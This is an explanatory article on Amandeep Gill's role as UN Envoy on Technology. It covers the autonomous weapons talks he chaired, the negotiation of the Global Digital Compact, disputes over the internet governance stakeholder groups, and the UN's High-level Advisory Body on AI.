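# Amandeep Gill's 2022 appointment as UN Envoy on Technology and his office's part in UN AI governance

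## The post of Envoy on Technology and why Gill was chosen

On 10 June 2022 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), appointed the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology. The Envoy advised the UN's leaders on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), and was the point of contact on the subject for governments, companies and campaigners. The Envoy had no power to make rules for them. Gill's office, a small staff in New York, worked on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that governments adopted in September 2024. It also supported the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that Guterres set up in October 2023. On 1 January 2025 a permanent UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), headed by Gill, replaced the Envoy's office.

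Governments make the UN's collective decisions in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. Most Assembly resolutions do not legally bind states, but they record what governments have agreed to and direct the UN's own work and spending. The Secretary-General runs the Secretariat, the UN's staff. He can commission a report, convene a panel or name an envoy on his own authority, but he cannot commit member states to the results. In a Carnegie Council interview, *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), Gill described how such an initiative can grow. Guterres had convened a panel on digital cooperation on his own authority, governments began to discuss its conclusions, and in 2022 the Assembly began its own process on the subject.

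Gill's rank, under-secretary-general, is the highest in the Secretariat below the Secretary-General and the Deputy Secretary-General. It placed him among Guterres's senior managers but did not come with a secure budget. The UN's regular budget is approved by the General Assembly and funded by dues from all member states. The Envoy's post instead relied on extrabudgetary funding, which is voluntary money that donors can stop giving. In 2021 most of it came from European countries and foundations, according to *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN.

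### What the Envoy could and could not do

The idea of an envoy goes back to the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres convened in July 2018. Melinda Gates, the philanthropist, and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired it. The panel's June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, listed things an envoy might do. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) quotes the list in its own history, *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. An envoy could spot problems early, provide "light-touch coordination" among the people working on them, bring the UN's scattered technology work together and advise the Secretary-General. The strongest proposed function was helping governments, civil society and businesses "to support compliance with agreed norms".

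That item did not survive into the post. Guterres answered the panel with a report to the Assembly, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), usually known as the Roadmap. He complained in it that international work on digital issues had become highly complex and not necessarily effective. It also had no common entry point, so developing countries, small firms and marginalised groups struggled to get a hearing. His remedy was an Envoy who would advise the UN's leadership on trends in technology, argue for digital cooperation, and serve outsiders as a "first port of call". He left out any role in compliance. (He also announced in the Roadmap that he would set up an advisory body on AI, which took him another three years.)

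The United Nations' vacancy notice of 16 December 2021, *Envoy on Technology* (2021), gives the most exact account of the job. The first duty listed is coordination. The Envoy would lead the implementation of the Roadmap "with full respect for the mandates of different UN entities". A mandate, in UN usage, is a task that governments have given to a particular body. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, works on connectivity, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) helps countries use digital tools for development. Each answers to its own governing body of states. The Envoy could ask them to coordinate their projects but had no power to make them do so.

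The Envoy would also be a senior advocate for digital cooperation and the first point of contact for outsiders who did not know which part of the UN to approach. The Envoy would facilitate dialogue on the Roadmap's recommendations, a role that did not include making decisions. The Envoy would also raise money for a trust fund that paid for the office and for work under the Roadmap. Few senior officials elsewhere have to find donors for their own staff, and an office in that position has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the governments that fund it.

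The notice also includes any other digital duties that the Secretary-General might assign. This allowed Guterres to give the office new work without going back to the Assembly for a new job description. The Compact, for example, does not appear in the list of duties.

None of the listed duties gave the Envoy power to compel anyone to act. He could not inspect an AI company, fine it or demand its data, and he had no vote in the Assembly and no authority over another agency's staff or spending. When his Carnegie Council interviewer suggested that the UN's other technology teams had their own mandates and that he worked with them without being in charge, Gill answered "Exactly", and he called his office "a service entity, an enabler, a catalyst". His example was a "common blueprint" for countries that want to digitise their public services and economies. ITU and UNDP had tools for judging how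 ready a country was, the UN's trade and development body had tools for e-commerce, and the Envoy's office was combining them into one set of guidance. Such work is useful but depends entirely on the other agencies' willingness to take part.

In November 2020 a coalition of non-governmental organisations sent Guterres a paper on the post, which it later attached to an open letter, *Civil Society Stakeholders' Position Paper on the modalities for the appointment* (2022). The coalition worried that UN agencies were making more deals with technology companies and that no UN office was responsible for monitoring them. It proposed that the Envoy become "if not a gatekeeper, at least a minder" for these deals, checking them for conflicts of interest and effects on human rights and privacy. The vacancy notice lists no such duty.

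### A false start and a disputed selection

Guterres appointed the first envoy, Fabrizio Hochschild, on 22 January 2021, according to the UN library's record of the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology* (2021). Hochschild had worked for the UN since 1988 and had run the preparations for its 75th anniversary. The digital unit attached to his anniversary office had produced the Roadmap, so he knew it well, though he described himself as a relative newcomer to technology.

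Hochschild served for less than two weeks before Guterres put him on leave while UN investigators looked into complaints from women who had worked for him, alleging harassment and abuse of authority. Reuters reported three complainants and PassBlue four. Some of the complaints dated from December 2020, before the appointment. Guterres said at a news conference on 28 January that he had heard of them only two days earlier, according to Peoples Gazette's *UN suspends first-ever technology envoy amid harassment scandal* (2021). Hochschild denied any wrongdoing and later challenged the investigators' findings, which the UN kept confidential. In December 2021 the UN decided not to renew his contract, and he appealed.

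Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Italian official one rank lower, was the UN's focal point on technology for well over a year. She served part-time as acting head of the office while keeping her job in the UN's economic and social department. In late 2021 she had three staff, all from the old anniversary office.

The way Guterres chose Hochschild, without an open call for candidates, annoyed people even apart from the complaints. A Western diplomat told PassBlue that the UN would normally ask member states to put forward qualified people, particularly women. In its November 2020 paper, the coalition had asked for an open and transparent process and a candidate with expertise in internet governance, digital technology and human rights. Not all of the critics objected to Hochschild himself. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, had pressed Guterres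 for transparency in October 2020, but it welcomed Hochschild's appointment in a statement and praised his experience in development and rights.

The second search began with a public notice, which was an improvement. Anyone could apply between 16 December 2021 and 27 January 2022, and the UN promised to check shortlisted candidates' backgrounds and screen them for conflicts of interest. On the last day, ninety organisations signed the *Civil Society Stakeholders' Position Paper* letter. They welcomed the open call and noted that the job description had taken up some of their earlier points, but they still asked for more time, the names of the applicants, the shortlist, and a timetable for the decision.

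Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that had joined the appeal, described the remaining problems in *Will the UN Step Up Transparency on the Tech Envoy Selection Process?* (2022). The UN had barely advertised the vacancy, which did not appear even on the web page of the Envoy's own office, and the six-week application window ran across the end-of-year holidays. The UN had also indicated that it would not disclose who had applied. (The same article puts Hochschild's appointment at the start of 2020, a year too early.) A more basic limit was that, under the vacancy notice, applications were "to supplement the Secretary-General's search and consultations", so Guterres could still pick someone who had not applied. The open call widened the field, but he still made the decision and did not have to explain it.

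European governments, which supplied much of the money, took a close interest in that choice. PassBlue reported that they had wanted an envoy who would push for regulation and hold companies such as Google to account. Late in 2021 several European countries were competing for the post, and Guterres had discussed filling it with a European Union official. PassBlue's sources thought the conversation might also concern long-term funding, since the ideal candidate would either bring money or persuade the Assembly to pay. The consultancy Access Partnership wrote in *UN Appoints Envoy on Technology* that people had expected one of the Europeans to win, but that Gill's appointment was well received.

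### What Gill brought to the job

Gill's career suggests why he appealed to Guterres, though outsiders cannot compare him with the other applicants because the UN did not publish the list. After taking a degree in electronics, he joined India's diplomatic service in 1992 and specialised in disarmament and strategic technologies. His doctorate, from King's College London, is about how states learn from one another in nuclear negotiations. From 2016 to 2018 he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva for arms control talks.

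He then became executive director and co-lead of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's secretariat, the staff behind the report in which the idea of an envoy first took shape. After the panel finished, he moved to the Geneva Graduate Institute to lead the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR), a project to promote responsible AI research for health (Geneva Graduate Institute, *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology*, 2022). By 2022 he knew the UN from the inside but had not spent his career on its staff, and some governments had asked for an outsider. He also had the technical grounding that critics had said Hochschild lacked. He had less experience with human rights and the internet's technical institutions, two areas the civil society coalition had stressed.

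The vacancy notice also asked for someone with a proven ability to build consensus. The UN's announcement, *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology*, credited Gill with helping to secure "high-impact international consensus recommendations" on regulating AI in autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. The weapons talks are the best evidence of how Gill worked before he became Envoy, but they also show how little a skilled chair can get from governments that do not want to be bound.

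### Chairing the talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons are, roughly, weapons that can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States have not agreed on a definition, as the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) explains in *What are LAWS?*. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty they negotiated in 1979 and 1980. States can add separate protocols on particular weapons to the treaty, and have added five so far, including one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers.

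After three years of informal meetings, the treaty's members set up a formal group of government experts in December 2016, and Gill chaired it in 2017 and 2018. The press profile *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) described him guiding 125 states through the subject while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pressed for an outright ban. The group worked by consensus, so any state could block a text, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India. Gill counted the participation of these countries as a strength of the forum, since an agreement without the countries building the technology would be worth little.

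A chair in this position controls the agenda, the order of discussion and many of the documents under discussion, but cannot force a decision by vote. In an article for the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), Gill explained how he used these powers. For the first formal meeting, in November 2017, he wrote a "food-for-thought paper" and organised panels of experts on the legal, ethical, military and technical sides of the subject. After five days the states agreed on two substantive points: the CCW was the right place for the discussion, and international humanitarian law (the law of war) applied fully to these weapons. Sceptical governments gave up little by accepting these points, and Gill conceded that the points left open whether states needed any new law. But the agreement let him narrow the following year's agenda to three topics: which systems the group was talking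 about, how people and machines should interact, and what the policy options were.

The states still disagreed about definitions, risks and benefits, and a pre-emptive ban. Gill dealt with this by keeping the group's conclusions, which were short and needed everyone's consent, separate from a longer chair's summary, which recorded the range of opinion without committing anyone to it. Governments on both sides of the ban debate could therefore have their arguments recorded without holding up the conclusions.

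On definitions, he steered the group away from seeking a technical line between acceptable and unacceptable machines. At its April 2018 session, the group instead used a diagram of the stages in a weapon's life, called the "sunrise slide". The stages ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and training, to the use of the weapon, the possibility of aborting an attack, and a review afterwards. At each stage the group could ask what human oversight would require. This looks like a clever move, because states that could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is could still say something about what commanders and engineers ought to do.

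In August 2018, the group produced ten "possible guiding principles". By Gill's account, the law of war applies to these weapons, and any use of the technology should comply with it. People cannot delegate their responsibility to machines, and someone must remain accountable for the use of force. States should review new weapons before deploying them, assess and reduce risks during development, and build in safeguards against hacking, theft and proliferation. They should not hamper civilian research or talk about AI as if it were human. In the tenth principle, the group repeated that the CCW was the appropriate framework. Its report also set out four policy options, including a legally binding constraint, without choosing among them.

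In 2019, under a different chair, the group added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, and the treaty's members endorsed the full set that November. Governments thus accepted, nearly unchanged, the text Gill had brought through in 2018. Guterres later cited the "2018-2019 guiding principles" as one of the existing "entry points" for governing AI worldwide, in remarks that the Center for AI and Digital Policy reproduces in *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*.

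Still, "recommendations on regulating" overstated what the principles do. They prohibit no weapon, and much of their content restates law that already applied. Campaigners who wanted a treaty saw them as a way for governments to look busy. Gill defended the agreement as "a plus for the multilateral ethic" at a bad time for cooperation, and said states could build any of the four options, including a binding one, on top of it. That view was reasonable in 2018 but has held up poorly since. Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, and in 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to work out the "elements of an instrument", again by consensus. But the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* lists the United States, Russia, China and India, Gill's own country, among the states that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

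At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled, Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*.

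## The Global Digital Compact and the office's part in it

Gill had chaired the weapons talks, but two ambassadors chaired the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. His office supplied submissions, ideas and advice. Some of the loudest arguments about the Compact were about ideas from the UN Secretariat that governments never adopted.

The Global Digital Compact is a text that governments negotiated and adopted as a political commitment. A treaty legally binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it, but governments neither signed nor ratified the Compact. They adopted it as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a General Assembly resolution. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill now leads, called it "a political agreement" in 2025 comments on another draft UN text. A government that ignores the Compact risks criticism at a review meeting but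 not a court case. Governments can still use such a text to assign work to the Secretary-General, and diplomats quote its wording in later negotiations, which is why they argue over that wording at length. Companies and civil society groups can endorse the Compact too, but they had no vote on its contents.

Governments set themselves five objectives in the Global Digital Compact. The first is to close digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's development goals. The others are to spread the benefits of the digital economy; foster an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights; develop responsible data governance that works across borders; and strengthen international governance of AI.

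### From proposal to adopted text

Guterres proposed a compact before Gill's appointment, in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the future of the UN. The United Nations' background note *Global Digital Compact* (2023) reproduces the passage, which says that the UN, governments, companies and civil society "could come together as a multi-stakeholder digital technology track" and agree on a compact in preparation for a Summit of the Future. On a plain reading, companies and civil society groups would have been parties to the agreement. The compact could also promote the regulation of AI.

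On 27 October 2022 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda, Eneström and Gatete, as co-facilitators of an "intergovernmental process". Their *Proposed roadmap for intergovernmental process on the Global Digital Compact* took its list of issues from Guterres's report, but it was now up to states to agree on the compact.

Gill acknowledged this early on. In ITU News' *Establishing the Global Digital Compact*, an interview from the ITU's 2022 conference in Bucharest, he said that the compact's details "would be determined by UN member states", but also that it "can't only be an intergovernmental effort". The two statements are consistent if outsiders supply arguments and governments decide, which is roughly what happened. A year later he was blunter, telling the session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice*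 (2023) that the process had "an intergovernmental bias in a sense with stakeholder input".

Outsiders could contribute in two ways in the first half of 2023. The Envoy's office ran a questionnaire and an online platform, open to anyone until 30 April. The co-facilitators held eight thematic "deep dives" between 27 March and 14 June, according to the timeline on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page. The office could collect and publish submissions, but it could not make delegations read them or explain why they had rejected any. In mid-2024 nineteen organisations from the technical community, including Canada's domain registry, CIRA, complained that they still could not tell how their contributions had affected any draft.

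The Secretariat had the most room for its own ideas in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), which Guterres issued in his own name and Gill explained in public. The brief is dated 25 April 2023, five days before the questionnaire closed. It came out on 24 May, when four of the eight deep dives had not yet taken place, so it cannot have drawn on the full consultation.

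Guterres wrote in the brief that member states would start and lead the work on the Compact, "with the full participation of other stakeholders". His most contested proposal was an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which he would convene to follow up on the Compact. The forum would be the hub of a "hub-and-spoke arrangement", with existing bodies as the spokes. Internet questions would stay with the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting for discussion that has no power to make decisions, and with technical bodies such as the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system. The new forum would review progress, using an annual report from the Secretariat, but would not negotiate anything. A "tripartite" advisory group would help set its agenda.

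The proposals were modest on paper, and Guterres offered them only as a basis for discussion. But whoever convenes the hub and writes the annual report has considerable influence over what others discuss. Participants at a June 2023 workshop, summarised in EuroDIG's *Let's promote the European vision for digital governance and cooperation* (2023), worried that the forum would duplicate the IGF.

The Secretariat could not turn any of these proposals into a commitment. On 1 September 2023 the Assembly settled the scope of the summit and asked its president to appoint co-facilitators for the Compact, according to IISD's *UNGA Decides on Elements for a Pact for the Future*. The president chose Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia for the Pact, and Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia for the Compact. In the appointment letter, the United Nations (2023)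 said the Compact would be annexed to the Pact "if intergovernmentally agreed", so governments could still choose to have no Compact.

Eneström and Milambo circulated their first full text, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them*. It no longer included the Digital Cooperation Forum. Over several revisions, governments reduced the UN's place in the text. The first revision, the United Nations' *GDC rev.1*, called the UN an "indispensable platform" for digital cooperation. The adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, calls it a "critical platform" and adds that governments will "harness existing processes".

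The co-facilitators released the third revision on 12 July under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. More than ten governments objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, so the talks continued through the summer. Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact at the opening of the summit. The Assembly set the amendment aside and adopted the Pact, with the Compact attached, on 22 September 2024.

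### The "tripartite" dispute

The workshop at the European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG) on 19 June 2023 also produced the sharpest dispute about Gill's own words. Gill, who joined online, said preparation for the new forum would be tripartite, involving governments, the private sector and "civil society, which includes all the actors from the technical community, academia".

The label matters because UN meetings often allocate speaking slots and advisory seats by group. If engineers count as civil society, they must share its places with human rights campaigners and universities. They also lose a claim they care about, that the people who keep the internet running have a role of their own.

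Costerton, Wilson and Curran, the heads of ICANN and the internet address registries for the Asia-Pacific region (APNIC) and North America (ARIN), answered on 21 August. In *The Global Digital Compact*, they called the plan a "top-down attempt to minimize the role of the technical community". They based their case on the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, and whose texts governments still use as their reference point on internet governance.

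Costerton and colleagues cited three UN documents. In paragraph 35 of the 2005 Tunis Agenda, governments set out roles for states, the private sector, civil society, and intergovernmental and other international organisations. In paragraph 36 they recognised the contribution of "the academic and technical communities within those stakeholder groups". Costerton and colleagues took this to mean that engineers are a distinct community contributing to all of the groups. They also cited the summit's ten-year review, in 2015, where governments listed "the technical and academic communities" alongside civil society and the private sector, and a 2005 expert report with separate paragraphs on the technical and academic communities. They concluded that the UN's own documents did not contain the tripartite structure that Gill described.

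The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who generally support ICANN's model, thought this was a poor reading. They argued that paragraph 35 names only states, business and civil society as stakeholder groups, and that the word "within" in paragraph 36 puts engineers inside those groups, much as Gill had done. They added that the UN has no power over internet standards, names or addresses, so its categories "do not matter all that much".

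The critics had the stronger argument about the 2005 text, while ICANN and its partners were more persuasive about the 2015 one. Gill's phrase was closer to the 2005 text. In context, it also looks less like a plan. *Heads up*, a mailing-list message (Iyortim, 2023), reproduced a July draft of the ICANN post in which Gill's quotation begins earlier, with his description of the forum as "a multistakeholder forum". The published post left that out. UN bodies were also inconsistent about the groupings. The programme for the ITU's *Global Digital Compact Informal Roundtable discussions*, which lists Gill among the speakers, put the technical community in a session with the private sector.

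In the adopted Compact, governments promise to work with companies, civil society, international organisations, "the technical and academic communities" and anyone else with a stake. The passage on internet governance has much the same list. This gives the technical community its own place, and ICANN announced that the community was "now formally recognized as a distinct stakeholder", but governments had already used nearly the same list nine years earlier.

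ICANN's complaint may have influenced the zero draft, which dropped the forum and listed engineers separately. In ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), Veni Markovski, its representative at the UN, took these changes as proof that the co-facilitators had heard the technical community. But others had also objected to the forum, and the co-facilitators did not publish their reasons for the changes.

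The same sentence of the Compact also changed in another way that got less attention. The first revision listed governments among the stakeholders working together. The final version begins "As governments, we will work" with the other stakeholders. The final text added a separate mention of engineers, but its "we" refers only to governments.

### The open letter of July 2024

A larger protest came on 1 July 2024, while the second revision was on the table. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and 37 others signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024), addressed to Guterres and Gill. Their argument that the Compact might centralise control of the internet goes roughly like this:

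1. Open, voluntary bodies built and maintain the internet's technical standards by consensus, and the spread of the internet shows that this method works.
2. The internet is a network of independent networks with no centre of control. This is "an essential property of the Internet, and not an accident".
3. Governments have good reason to act against online harms, which engineers cannot fix through technical design alone. But laws that impose a hierarchy on technical matters would erode the design that made the internet useful.
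4. Some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance".
5. Governments are negotiating the Compact among themselves, and everyone else has had "only weak ways to participate", so nobody in the room is well placed to catch the mistake.

The signatories therefore asked member states, Guterres and Gill to keep any proposals consistent with the multistakeholder way of running the internet.

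The fifth premise is the easiest to defend, since Gill himself had conceded the "intergovernmental bias". The argument depends most on the fourth, which has the least support because the signatories cited no paragraph of the draft. There is also a gap between the third and fourth premises, because a UN meeting on AI or data policy would centralise something but would not put a hierarchy over the protocols that carry internet traffic.

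Much of the missing evidence was in proposals from governments. In *Who will control the internet?*, a report for the development news site Devex, Lynch (2024) traced the letter partly to amendments that the Group of 77 and China had proposed in June. The Group of 77 is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The bloc and China wanted governments at the UN to have a "leading role" in decisions about how the internet is run, and wanted to downgrade the IGF and the World Summit process. Western diplomats told Lynch that the bloc was unlikely to get all of this but would have considerable influence on the result.

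People worried about two kinds of centralisation and often treated them as one. The first was a shift of decisions from engineers to governments, which the Group of 77 and China wanted. The second was a shift of influence to the Secretariat in New York, partly at the expense of agencies such as ITU. Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council who signed the letter, objected to the second kind, telling Lynch that Gill wanted to "seize control of the process and centralize governance in the U.N." Gill's office was partly responsible for that worry because of the hub-and-spoke forum and the proposals for new AI bodies, which the United States called premature. It could not have given governments the control the Group of 77 wanted, even if it had shared that aim.

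The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups with strong roots in developing countries, called the letter's fears "misplaced and alarmist". It pointed out that governments had promised in the draft to work with all stakeholders. It argued that a government duty to connect people is not a takeover, and that markets had left "half the world still offline". (The figure in Guterres's brief was 2.7 billion people, about a third.) The Forum also disputed the letter's opening premise, writing that the inclusive, bottom-up internet governance its signatories praised was "aspirational" and that a few large companies already controlled much of the online world.

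This last objection is the strongest because, if a handful of firms already dominate online life, keeping governments out does not leave power dispersed. It gives less support to critics of the technical standards bodies, since Google's dominance in search has little bearing on who should assign internet addresses. The coalition's point about the draft also has a timing problem, because its members quoted the third revision, which came out eleven days after the letter.

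David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, took a middle position in his interview with Lynch. He saw nothing wrong with the UN collecting scientific findings on AI, and he did not think Gill wanted to undo the technical arrangements that let networks work together. But he worried that the more such work moves to UN headquarters, the more it becomes "a state-dominated environment", whatever the officials there intend. Norms could then drift towards state control, and the habits that keep the internet connected across borders could slowly weaken. Kaye's argument is more plausible than the letter's because it does not depend on a hostile draft or an ambitious envoy. It is also harder to test, since a slow drift might not show up in any one document.

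On 19 August, according to Bot Populi, Cerf and Carol Roach, who chaired the IGF's advisory group, wrote to the co-facilitators to endorse the third revision and its main proposals on internet governance. Bot Populi called this "backtracking". It may have been, but in the third revision the co-facilitators had restored the established term "Internet governance" and reaffirmed the IGF as the main place to discuss it, so a critic of the second revision could accept the third without changing his mind.

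### The final text and the 2025 review

The adopted Compact gives little support to the fear of a takeover of the internet's technical core, because governments created no new UN authority over standards, names or addresses. In the third revision, they had written that internet governance "must remain global in nature". They changed this in the final text to say that it must continue to be "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", as the letter's signatories had asked. Governments also recognised the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform and promised to support it, including with voluntary funding.

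The governments that wanted a larger role also won a reference in the final text to "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from Tunis about governments carrying out their public policy role on an equal footing with each other. Governments have disagreed for two decades about what it requires in practice, so including it again prolongs the dispute.

A better test came in December 2025, when governments held the twenty-year review of the World Summit. They could have used it to shift internet governance towards New York, or to let the IGF lapse when its mandate ran out that year. Instead, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December, made the IGF a permanent forum of the UN, which the Assembly had until then renewed for fixed terms. Governments also called for a stronger IGF secretariat and invited Guterres to propose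 stable funding for it. The secretariat stays in the UN's economic and social department rather than moving to ODET, the office that had by then replaced the Envoy's.

The review did not settle the tripartite dispute. In paragraph 88 governments reaffirmed the Tunis definition of internet governance as the work of "Governments, the private sector and civil society". Three paragraphs later they listed the technical and academic communities separately. Both sides of the 2023 argument can therefore quote the document, although governments now use the longer list when they describe who should take part.

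Governments also did not put ODET at the centre of the UN's digital work. ODET had asked them to give the UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates the agencies in this field, a permanent secretariat under the board of UN agency heads that the Secretary-General chairs. They instead gave the secretariat to ITU and had the group's chair rotate every year. They applauded the IGF and commended ITU, but they used only the verb "note" for ODET's establishment, which expresses no approval in UN drafting.

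ODET also objected to a plan for a joint road map to "integrate" the Compact's commitments into the World Summit's older processes. It called the plan redundant and complained that a text adopted by heads of government would rank below one adopted by ministers. Governments ordered the road map anyway, but replaced the language about integration with a call for "coherence" between the two. They left the Compact's own review to a separate Assembly meeting in 2027.

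## The High-level Advisory Body on AI and what governments kept of its proposals

The High-level Advisory Body on AI drafted proposals for the Compact's passages on AI while governments were negotiating the text. Guterres had convened the body in October 2023, at first for one year, and picked its members for their expertise. Governments had no duty to follow its advice or even to answer it. Guterres asked the body to consider, among other things, whether the world needed a new international agency for AI. The members decided against one for the time being and made seven smaller recommendations. Governments included two of these in the Compact in recognisable form.

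### The members and their two reports

The UN first planned for up to 32 experts, according to its early web page on the group, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Guterres appointed 39, from 33 countries, after receiving more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Mira Murati of OpenAI and Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar involved in her country's AI policy. All members served in a personal capacity, so Manyika's support for the body's proposals did not commit Google to them.

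In their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023), the members listed seven functions that should be carried out but avoided the question of which institutions should do so. They ranked the functions by "hardness", from scientific assessment as the softest to setting and enforcing norms as the hardest. The model for scientific assessment was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The report's timetable allowed 6 to 12 months for setting up scientific assessments and more than three years for enforcement and verification.

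The members then held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. Some organisations wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth". But the feedback was that the harder functions would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them.

The final report, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared on 19 September 2024. The members wrote that governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". They named developments that might change that: AI systems that people could not control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of the day. They also admitted that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. They proposed that scientists keep watch, which helps only if governments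 can then build an agency faster than the technology develops.

### Gill's double role

Gill was a member of the body, and his office ran its secretariat. The terms of reference provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary". Both reports list 39 names, including Gill's with no special title, so he was presumably the member secretary. His official UN biography, *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill*, also says he served on the body.

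The United Nations' project document *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2023) sets out the practical arrangements. Most of the $357,581 budget was for flying members to a meeting in New York, but up to $63,317 went to the Envoy's office for help with the interim report, including consultants to do research and "aid drafting". Unless the parties agreed otherwise in writing, the office had to clear all communications about the body's work. Its staff were also to link that work to the Compact negotiations.

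Donors funded the Advisory Body, as they did the Envoy's office. In its final report, the Advisory Body thanked eleven governments, including those of Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, along with the European Union, the Omidyar Network Fund and the international organisation of French-speaking countries. The United States and China are not on the list. Under the project document, donors would also sit on an advisory group that met quarterly to give "strategic and technical advice".

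All of this gives reason to doubt the body's independence. Whoever prepares the papers, hires the drafters and clears the public statements can influence a group of busy people who meet in person three times. Gill also had a stake in one of the recommendations. The members proposed a new AI office in the Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, and his own small, donor-funded office was the obvious base for it. "Amandeep is looking for a job," an unnamed observer told Lynch of Devex.

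On the other side, Gill was one of 39 members, and neither co-chair worked for him. Most of the members had careers and reputations that did not depend on the UN. Any such panel needs a secretariat, and it was useful to have someone who knew what governments would tolerate. The terms of reference invited detailed plans for an international agency, which would have been a better opportunity for bureaucratic expansion, but the members declined to recommend one. They also signed the report only as a "majority consensus", which bound no one to every point.

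The defence is convincing for the body's analysis and most of its recommendations, but less so for the AI office, in which Gill had a direct interest. Making him secretary but not a member would have removed much of the problem with few drawbacks.

### The case for a UN role, and the objections

The members argue that no country can govern AI alone because it crosses borders. They add that most countries have no part in the existing international schemes, which are not coordinated with one another. They conclude that the UN should fill these gaps because it has nearly universal membership and a body of agreed law.

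AI clearly crosses borders. Companies gather data and minerals from around the world and sell the same model in many countries, while a regulator's powers end at the border. But this doesn't mean that every country has to take part in governing it. A few countries host the companies that build the most capable systems, and an agreement among them might reduce the largest risks faster than a conference of 193 countries. The members replied that control by a small group would not last because the technology spreads. They also conceded that global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable".

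The Advisory Body supported the claim that many countries are left out by checking participation in seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. These included the OECD's AI principles, a G7 statement and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety. It found that 118 countries were party to none of the seven, including 48 of the 54 African states. No member of the UN's group of Western countries was among the 118.

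The sample affects the result because several of the initiatives came from clubs of mostly rich countries. The seven countries that belong to all seven schemes are the members of the G7, and no others could have qualified because the sample includes a G7 statement. The count also leaves out two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which UNESCO's member states adopted together. Signing a non-binding declaration also does not by itself make a country govern AI any better. Still, the figure supports the narrower point that most governments had no say in drafting the texts that were becoming the reference points.

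The evidence of poor coordination came partly from technical standards. By June 2024, the main standards bodies had published 117 AI standards without agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". The UN's own work was also poorly coordinated, with 44 entities reporting 50 documents on AI governance between them. The objection is that overlap can be useful while nobody knows which rules work, and that a new office can easily become another body to coordinate. The Advisory Body's members accepted that some selectivity and experimentation made sense at an early stage.

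The United States disputed the last step of the argument, that the UN should fill the gaps. In a confidential paper that it shared with other governments in 2024, and that Lynch reported in July, it called proposals for new UN mechanisms on AI "premature", arguing that governments had no clear, shared understanding of what existing UN agencies were unable to do. The objection covered "new processes, panels, funds, partnership, and/or mechanisms", which included nearly everything the Advisory Body proposed.

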